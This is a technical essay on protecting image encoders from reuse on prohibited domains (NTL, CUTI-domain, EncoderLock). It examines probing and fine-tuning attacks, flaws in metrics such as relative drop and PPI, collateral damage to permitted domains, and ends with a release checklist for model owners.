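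An attacker with labels can always ignore them, so the labelled attacks were just worse training procedures. Fine-tuning all the weights of the CUTI-domain model from its old last layer wrecked the network, leaving accuracy near chance on both domains, at 8.8 per cent on prohibited pictures and 10.1 per cent on authorised ones. For H-NTL, the choice between the old last layer and a new one made the difference between 53.3 and 10.4 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. A lower learning rate or a gentler start might have changed several of these numbers.

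Probes and fine-tuning also give different results on ordinary encoders. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports that the best linear probe on a frozen encoder ranked a random abnormal case above a random normal one 60.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Fine-tuning all the weights raised this to 84.0 per cent. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, compared seven training methods on nine classification datasets. One of them, LeJEPA, came first on five datasets when the encoder was frozen but on only two after fine-tuning. A successful probe is proof of a leak, but if the weights are published and the probe fails, the owner still has to test labelled fine-tuning and the unlabelled attacks.

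### Do NTL encoders survive probing?

The two groups that have put new heads on NTL models seem to contradict each other. Ding and colleagues recovered 77.3 per cent accuracy on USPS from an encoder whose owner had prohibited it. Hong and colleagues recovered nothing on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and STL. The fuller results from Ding and colleagues, all for VGG-11 with new heads, make the picture less stark:

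| Authorised → prohibited | Unprotected | NTL | CUTI-domain | Supervised EncoderLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M → USPS | 94.7 | 77.3 | 90.6 | 17.8 |
| MNIST → USPS | 96.4 | 78.1 | 93.6 | 8.5 |
| SVHN → USPS | 92.7 | 88.4 | 91.3 | 19.7 |
| Synthetic → MNIST | 97.1 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 11.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST-M | 71.5 | 72.6 | 61.5 | 14.6 |
| Synthetic → MNIST-M | 71.5 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 40.9 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 68.2 | 33.7 | 56.1 | 23.2 |
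| USPS → synthetic | 87.1 | 28.2 | 77.7 | 16.9 |
| USPS → MNIST-M | 65.2 | 12.8 | 33.7 | 15.6 |

NTL offers no protection with SVHN authorised and MNIST-M prohibited, but with USPS authorised its result on MNIST-M is lower than EncoderLock's. It tends to fail when the prohibited digits are plain, as in USPS and MNIST, and to work when the authorised digits are plain and the prohibited ones are busy. Plain digits are easy to classify from almost any set of features, so part of the 77.3 per cent may be due to how easy USPS is. Harder images, such as those in CIFAR-10 and STL, might have given a lower figure.

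The groups also froze different parts of the network. Ding and colleagues count the convolutional layers as the encoder and replace all the dense layers after them. Judging by the size of their smallest head, the embedding has about 25,000 numbers. Hong and colleagues keep everything except the last layer, so their new head receives features that have passed through more of the protected network. This difference can decide whether a probe finds any signal. In an encoder of brain recordings built by Jeon and colleagues, an early stage scored 0.708 on a motor task, but the later layers lost the signal and the final output scored 0.507, where guessing gives 0.5.

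Poor training of the new head may also be a cause, and a result in NTLBench hints at this. After training a new last layer on prohibited pictures alone, Hong and colleagues also measured its accuracy on authorised pictures, where a head that had learned nothing should score about 10 per cent. It scored 33.9 per cent for the NTL model, 30.2 for CUTI-domain, and between 19.1 and 21.8 for the other three. The head apparently learned something about the classes from the prohibited embeddings, even though it classified the prohibited pictures no better than chance. This could happen if those embeddings lay in a tight bunch far from the rest. The small differences within the bunch would push the weights in a useful direction, which would improve accuracy on the widely spread authorised pictures, but the head would still give every picture in the bunch the same answer. With only one run for each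 of the five models, the evidence is thin, and luck could account for some of it.

Probing every layer of an NTL model for each pair of datasets would settle most of this. Someone could save the embeddings after each layer, standardise them, and run ridge regression and nearest neighbours on them, with an untrained network for comparison. If the classes in CIFAR-10 and STL are readable after the convolutional layers but not before the last layer, the choice of layer explains the conflict. If they become readable at the last layer once the features are standardised, the original probe failed to train. If they aren't readable at any layer, NTL protects photographs better than digits, and the unlabelled attacks must rebuild the classes by changing the weights.

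### Three metrics and where they mislead

The simplest measure, relative drop, is the share of the original accuracy that the protection removes. Ding and colleagues compute it from probe accuracies:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{a_o - a_m}{a_o}$$

where $a_o$ is the accuracy of a probe on the original encoder and $a_m$ the accuracy on the modified one. The NTL paper reports similar percentages, but from the head that ships with the model, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

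Relative drop doesn't account for chance accuracy. If the original accuracy is 90 per cent and protection reduces the attacker to guessing, the drop is 44 per cent with two equally common classes but about 99 per cent with a hundred. The measure also gives higher scores to accuracies below chance. TDSO's cut from 66 to 1 per cent on MNIST-M counts as a drop of 98 per cent, while a fall to 10 per cent, roughly chance, would count as 85, even though an accuracy of 1 per cent reveals more about the labels than guessing would. Dividing by $a_o - c$ instead of $a_o$, where $c$ is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, fixes the first problem, but the second requires the owner to examine the model's answers.

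Hong and colleagues combine the two domains in a single figure called overall performance, from authorised accuracy (SA) and prohibited accuracy (TA):

$$OA = \frac{SA + (100 - TA)}{2}$$

A model that is perfect on both domains has an overall performance of 50, and so does a model that guesses on both domains with ten balanced classes. The figure is especially misleading after an attack. One labelled attack on H-NTL restored prohibited accuracy to 53.3 per cent and left overall performance at 65.7. Another reached a prohibited accuracy of only 10.4 per cent but ruined authorised accuracy, which left overall performance at 54.3. The lower score makes the failed attack look like the greater threat. For attacks that use prohibited pictures, Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking on prohibited accuracy alone, and an owner should do the same.

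The Protection Performance Index of Ding and colleagues uses ratios:

$$PPI = \frac{a_o^T / a_m^T}{a_o^B / a_m^B}$$

$T$ is the prohibited domain and $B$ is a base domain, either the authorised one or an admissible one. The numerator is the factor by which accuracy on the prohibited domain fell, and the denominator is the same factor for the base domain. An unprotected encoder scores 1, and higher scores are better.

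The original encoder's accuracy is 94.2 per cent on MNIST-M, the authorised dataset, and 94.7 per cent on USPS, the prohibited one. Supervised EncoderLock lowers these to 93.5 and 17.8 per cent. Prohibited accuracy falls by a factor of 5.32 (94.7/17.8) and authorised accuracy by a factor of 1.007 (94.2/93.5), so the index is about 5.3.

| Encoder | Authorised accuracy | Prohibited accuracy | Relative drop (per cent) | Overall performance | PPI |
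|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.2 | 94.7 | 0 | 49.8 | 1.00 |
| Supervised EncoderLock | 93.5 | 17.8 | 81 | 87.9 | 5.3 |
| Unsupervised EncoderLock | 93.3 | 30.7 | 68 | 81.3 | 3.1 |
| NTL | 81.6 | 77.3 | 18 | 52.2 | 1.06 |
| CUTI-domain | 66.6 | 90.6 | 4 | 38.0 | 0.74 |

CUTI-domain's index is below 1 because, once the attacker trains new heads, the protection has harmed the authorised domain more than the prohibited one. All the measures rank the four protections in the same order here.

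The index becomes unreliable when prohibited accuracy is near chance, because it divides by that accuracy. On USPS, a probe that always answers "0" scores 17.89 per cent, and one that always answers "6" scores 8.47. Neither has learned anything from the pictures, but the second gives an index more than twice as high. With USPS prohibited, the published index for supervised EncoderLock is 11.4 when MNIST is authorised and 5.3 when MNIST-M is. But the first encoder's prohibited accuracy is 8.47 per cent, the same as always answering "6", so its higher index is no reason to think it is better protected.

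An owner is better off reporting the two accuracies separately, next to the reference points. A single number, such as a ratio or average, doesn't show which accuracy changed or whether the remaining accuracy is useful to an attacker.

### What to compare a probe's accuracy with

The lowest reference is chance, which for uneven classes should be the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. For USPS this is 17.89 per cent, not 10. A lower result usually means that the head gives the same answer for every input or has learned the wrong labels, and it doesn't make the encoder any safer.

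An untrained encoder is a more demanding reference. The owner gives the same architecture random weights and probes it in the same way. Random features can be informative because they scramble the input without discarding much of it, and a linear head with enough of them can pick out almost any smooth pattern. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, about 100 random features were enough to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly.

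The advantage of trained over random weights varies a great deal. Jeon and colleagues found that random weights matched or beat trained ones for half of their models on sleep and emotion recordings. Major and colleagues found that trained encoders did better in only 29 of 63 classification comparisons using linear probes. In *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, an encoder called hBehaveMAE beat the same encoder with random weights by 16.2 points on one dataset and 4.3 on another. These studies concern brain signals, other time series and animal movement, so their figures don't apply to photographs, but the same comparison is useful there. If a probe reaches 40 per cent accuracy on a protected encoder and 45 per cent on the same encoder with random weights, the owner's training no longer helps the attacker, even though 40 per cent is well above chance.

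This also means there is little point in pushing accuracy below the random twin's. Anyone can generate random weights, so an attacker who finds the protected encoder worse will use those instead.

Ding and colleagues count an encoder as secure if a probe on it does not beat a model trained from scratch and the loss of authorised accuracy is within 2 per cent. They tested supervised EncoderLock on VGG-11 with three pairs (MNIST to USPS, USPS to MNIST, and MNIST-M to USPS), and all three passed. The unprotected encoders failed because probes on them always beat training from scratch. For MNIST-M to USPS, they report an authorised accuracy loss of 0.17 per cent, though their comparison with NTL implies about 0.7 per cent, which is also within the limit.

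The criterion is sensible, but its result depends on how many labelled pictures the attacker has. A model trained from scratch on 100 pictures is usually poor, so a weakly protected encoder may still beat it. A model trained from scratch on 100,000 may be so good that even an unprotected encoder would pass. The owner should therefore compare the encoder with a model trained from scratch across the range of labelled pictures an attacker might have. The comparison also assumes that the probe trained properly. A head that always gives the same answer will always score below a model trained from scratch, and in two of the three pairs the accuracies exactly match those of a constant answer.

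For an attacker without labels, the better reference is what public models achieve on their own. No published study of these protections makes this comparison for frozen embeddings. The nearest evidence is DIFO's mixed record on NTLBench. An owner can make the comparison with three measurements on the same unlabelled pictures, using true labels only for scoring:

1. Label the pictures with the best public models, for example by asking CLIP for the closest class name and correcting its answers with clusters from DINOv3.
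2. Train a head on the protected encoder's embeddings with those guessed labels.
3. Train another head on the protected and public embeddings joined together, again with the guessed labels.

If neither head beats the public models alone, the protected encoder does not help this attacker. The third measurement matters because an encoder that is useless by itself may still contain information that the public ones lack.

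This reference could change the conclusion about the military vehicles. New heads on the unprotected ResNet-18 reached 60.55 per cent with true labels, but Ding and colleagues don't report how well public models do on the same photographs. If CLIP gets 70 per cent from the class names alone, the unprotected encoder may have been little use to an attacker, and protecting it would reduce authorised accuracy for very little benefit. For rare medical scans, public models may perform close to chance, so even a probe accuracy of 30 per cent could be a real leak.

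## Checking what the protection costs on permitted data

Even if the protection passes every test on tanks, the encoder may have become worse at telling delivery lorries apart. The owner can check by training new heads on permitted data for both the original and protected encoders and comparing their accuracy. Accuracy on authorised data usually holds up because the training loss includes a term for it. The loss has no term for admissible domains, and accuracy on one of them fell by 83 percentage points in the digit experiments.

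### Why damage spreads

A weight that helps an encoder respond to the wheels of army lorries also helps it respond to those of delivery lorries, so changing that weight will probably make the encoder worse at both.

Most research on this effect concerns machine unlearning. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, calculated the damage for a linear model whose owner forgets one example by training to increase the loss on it. Compared with a model retrained without that example, the extra loss on a kept example is roughly

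$$\Delta \approx c\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

where $x_f$ holds the features of the forgotten example, $x_q$ holds those of the kept one, and $c$ is the same for every kept example. If the feature vectors have length 1, the product in brackets is their cosine similarity. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 then suffers nine times as much as one with 0.3. Dolgova and Stich saw the same tendency when they removed the digit 9 from an MNIST classifier: the digits with embeddings closest to the 9s lost the most accuracy.

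Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether the sharing causes the damage. They trained six language models on Wikipedia and, in five of them, confined what the model learned about biology to a small part of the network for some or all of the training. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. For the same amount of forgetting, the models that kept biology most separate lost about a quarter as much on other subjects with two of the methods, and about three quarters as much with the third. The damage was greater in related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than in distant ones. Someone about to train a new encoder could try separating the domains from the start, but this doesn't help an owner whose encoder is already trained.

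Similarity may not fully explain the damage. *UPCORE* (2025), also about language models, reports that damage rose with the variety of the forgotten data and had no strong correlation with the similarity of gradients. If this holds for images, a broad prohibition would reduce accuracy on permitted data more than a narrow one. Zero-shot EncoderLock fits this pattern, since the prompts refined for variety reduced authorised accuracy the most.

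There are also cases where no encoder can harm one domain and spare the other. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies linear encoders designed to slow an attacker's training of a new head. Training is slow when the largest singular value of the matrix $\theta^\top K \theta$ is many times its smallest, where $\theta$ is the encoder and $K$ describes the directions in which the pictures vary. If permitted and prohibited pictures vary most along the same directions, in the same order, no $\theta$ can make training slow on one and fast on the other.

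Zheng and colleagues also tested their method on deep networks, authorising ImageNet and prohibiting photographs of car models. ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2 to 62.4 per cent on a ResNet-18 but rose from 81.8 to 82.8 per cent on a vision transformer, so the effect on authorised data also depends on the network. The protection may be weaker than the theory suggests, because, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a large ratio of singular values is necessary for slow training but doesn't guarantee it.

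### How far similarity predicts the result

Ding and colleagues passed pictures from each dataset through a separate network and measured the cosine similarity of the features. Here are four pairs beside the results of supervised EncoderLock on VGG-11:

| Authorised → prohibited | Similarity | Classes in the prohibited set | Prohibited accuracy after protection (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 100 | 1.2 |
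| MNIST → EMNIST | 0.94 | 47 | 32.0 |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 0.77 | 10 | 41.4 |
| USPS → synthetic digits | 0.89 | 10 | 16.9 |

The first two rows show the expected pattern, as do CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have a similarity of 0.97. Ding and colleagues found CIFAR-100 harder to block than digits when CIFAR-10 was authorised. But USPS and synthetic digits are also very similar, and the protection worked well on that pair while reducing authorised accuracy by only about one point. A high similarity score is a reason to test a pair carefully, but it doesn't determine the outcome.

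### Damage to other digits

Each digit experiment authorises one dataset and prohibits another, which leaves three admissible ones. The version of EncoderLock that does less harm differs between the two experiments below, both on VGG-11.

| Authorised → prohibited | Admissible dataset | Unprotected | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → USPS | MNIST | 95.3 | 12.0 | 94.2 |
| | MNIST-M | 71.5 | 51.9 | 70.3 |
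| | Synthetic | 97.0 | 84.8 | 96.9 |
| USPS → synthetic | MNIST | 97.7 | 96.8 | 88.0 |
| | SVHN | 58.2 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| | MNIST-M | 65.2 | 57.5 | 42.3 |

With SVHN authorised and USPS prohibited, the supervised version made the encoder almost useless on MNIST, while the unsupervised version barely affected its performance there. The unsupervised version also did slightly better on the prohibited digits (17.1 per cent against 19.7, where lower is better) and much better on the authorised ones (94.7 against 87.3), so even an owner with labels would have done better to use it. With USPS authorised and synthetic digits prohibited, the supervised version did less harm on all three admissible datasets.

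The reversal may come from the authorised data. The unsupervised loss requires the encoder to keep individual authorised pictures distinct. Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) vary in colour, background and typeface, so this preserves many features that are also needed to recognise other digits. Scans of envelopes (USPS) vary much less. With the unsupervised version, admissible datasets lost an average of 0.5 points in the two published experiments with SVHN authorised and 33 points in the two with USPS authorised. Four experiments are too few to confirm this explanation, but an owner with labels can easily train both versions and compare them.

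Authorised accuracy barely reflected the damage. In the second experiment, the unsupervised version lowered authorised accuracy only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent, while SVHN accuracy fell by two thirds.

The cosine similarity scores didn't predict which permitted datasets would lose the most accuracy either. Synthetic digits are closer to USPS than MNIST is (0.89 against 0.71), yet when the owner prohibited USPS, supervised EncoderLock reduced accuracy by 12 points on the synthetic digits and by 83 on MNIST. When the owner kept SVHN authorised and prohibited MNIST-M, accuracy fell to 17.3 per cent on MNIST and didn't fall at all on USPS, although the two are about equally similar to MNIST-M. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the cosine scores, but someone who knew that MNIST-M is made from MNIST might have guessed it.

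Ding and colleagues report nine such experiments. Averaged over all 27 admissible results, supervised EncoderLock lowered accuracy by 21 points, NTL by 19, unsupervised EncoderLock by 13 and CUTI-domain by 7. Two of their tables list the unprotected accuracy on SVHN as 53.8 per cent, but their main results list 90.4. These averages use 90.4 because several protected encoders scored close to 90. Supervised EncoderLock does at least as much damage to neighbouring domains as NTL, though it makes the prohibited classes much harder for a new head to recognise. CUTI-domain does the least damage but leaves the prohibited classes easy to recognise.

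### Nine datasets and a misleading average

Digits are an easy case. Hong and colleagues compared protections on nine datasets, using the head supplied with the model. Each cell gives accuracy on authorised data, then accuracy on prohibited data, in per cent.

| Collection | Unprotected | NTL | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | CUPI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7 / 56.0 | 95.6 / 12.2 | 97.0 / 9.5 | 97.5 / 9.6 | 96.7 / 8.8 |
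| Rotated MNIST | 99.2 / 62.4 | 98.7 / 12.3 | 99.2 / 15.5 | 99.0 / 10.8 | 98.8 / 21.0 |
| CIFAR-10 and STL | 88.2 / 65.7 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 87.2 / 9.9 | 86.0 / 11.3 |
| VisDA (renderings and photographs) | 86.8 / 37.7 | 82.0 / 10.9 | 85.3 / 8.9 | 86.5 / 8.6 | 84.6 / 8.2 |
| TerraInc (wildlife cameras) | 93.6 / 14.9 | 90.0 / 8.8 | 87.9 / 0.8 | 88.4 / 14.6 | 92.4 / 1.3 |
| Office-Home (65 kinds of object) | 66.4 / 36.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
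| DomainNet (345 kinds of object) | 45.6 / 9.9 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 33.3 / 2.1 | 0.8 / 0.3 |

NTL lowered authorised accuracy by 1.9 points on VLCS and 3.7 on PACS, the other two collections. SOPHON, the fifth protection in the comparison, lowered it by 2.5 points on digits and 20.4 on Office-Home.

DomainNet is the worst case by far. The unprotected model scored only 9.9 per cent on the prohibited pictures, so it was already of little use to an attacker. NTL reduced that score by 8.5 points but also reduced authorised accuracy by 38 points. H-NTL reduced authorised accuracy by 12 points, and CUPI-domain left the model useless on both domains.

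Hong and colleagues note that the methods fail to strike a balance on complex data, but they don't say why. One plausible reason is that a small network needs all its features to learn 345 classes. Ding and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem on Facebook's vision transformer, where blocking CIFAR-100 reduced authorised accuracy more than blocking any of the ten-class sets.

The averages make this hard to see. Over the nine collections, NTL lowers authorised accuracy from 83.0 to 76.3 per cent, but DomainNet accounts for 4.2 of the 6.7 points, and the other eight collections lose 2.8 points each on average. Hong and colleagues rank CUTI-domain first overall by the same averages, yet an owner with hundreds of classes who chose it on that basis would lose more than two thirds of the authorised accuracy on data like DomainNet. Each cell is also an average over several pairs of domains,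 so it can hide further failures.

An average over a single dataset can also hide damage to part of it. Dolgova and Stich tested methods for removing the effect of half the couch pictures from a CIFAR-100 classifier and compared the results with retraining. One method, influence unlearning, was only 0.3 points worse than retraining when measured on all the kept training pictures, but 25 points worse on the kept couch pictures.

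### Computing cost and settings

Training EncoderLock takes at most 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 1,000 processor-hours for Facebook's transformer. On small digit images, 100 rounds with a ResNet-18 would take about 15 minutes for the supervised version and about 78 minutes for the unsupervised version. On large photographs of vehicles, 100 unsupervised rounds would take nearly 13 hours at the published speed, so the runs used for the six-hour figure presumably stopped before round 50. The protected encoder runs as fast as the original.

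An owner can therefore train many versions with different settings, mainly the number of weights to change in each round and the strength of the penalty $\alpha$. Ding and colleagues varied both with MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited. With too few weights per round, 100 rounds of training weren't enough. Changing more weights per round altered the encoder more than necessary, which they expect to harm its general usefulness. Authorised accuracy held up at every penalty strength they tried. They didn't measure performance on admissible domains in these tests.

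Changing only a few weights does not reliably preserve performance on those domains, and which weights change seems to matter much more than how many. With MNIST authorised, supervised EncoderLock changed about 0.06 per cent of VGG-11's weights, and admissible datasets lost 35 points on average. With synthetic digits authorised, it changed about 0.18 per cent, and they lost 4 points.

### A release checklist

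1. **List the permitted domains to test.** Include the authorised domain, the uses that matter most to customers, the closest neighbours of the prohibited domain (rifles as well as lorries, in the case of tanks) and something unrelated. Dolgova and Stich use a quick check that an owner could borrow: take one training step that increases the loss on the unwanted data, in a copy of the model, and see which other pictures lose accuracy.
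2. **Set the limits before training.** The 2 per cent limit that Ding and colleagues suggest covers only the authorised domain, so the owner has to choose a limit for each admissible domain as well. A company might allow 2 per cent where it has paying customers and 10 per cent elsewhere. Apply the limit to every domain separately, and look at the worst class in each.
3. **Protect the neighbours during training.** Add pictures of delivery lorries to the data whose accuracy the loss preserves. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) does something similar for language models by sampling kept examples more often when they lie close to the forgotten ones.
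4. **Keep some neighbours out of training.** Dolgova and Stich prove for a simple model that extra training can repair the kept examples without repairing unseen ones nearby. Testing on the lorries used in training could therefore hide the damage.
5. **Run every test on the same saved encoder.** An owner who takes the prohibited accuracy from one training run and the permitted accuracy from another may describe an encoder that doesn't exist.
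6. **Restrict access if no version meets all the limits.** *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) gives a condition under which damage is unavoidable, at least for small steps: no change to the weights achieves the required forgetting without increasing the loss on kept data. A stricter forgetting target makes this more likely.

The owner can restrict access by keeping the original encoder on a private server and giving embeddings only to vetted customers. Everyone else gets answers from heads that the owner has trained for permitted tasks. They lose the ability to build their own heads, but the encoder still works as well on lorries as it did before. Restricting access is the better choice if the company's largest customer sorts delivery lorries and every protected version fails on them. An owner who wants to publish the weights can't use this approach, and must accept the damage to permitted tasks,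 accept the risk of misuse, or not publish.
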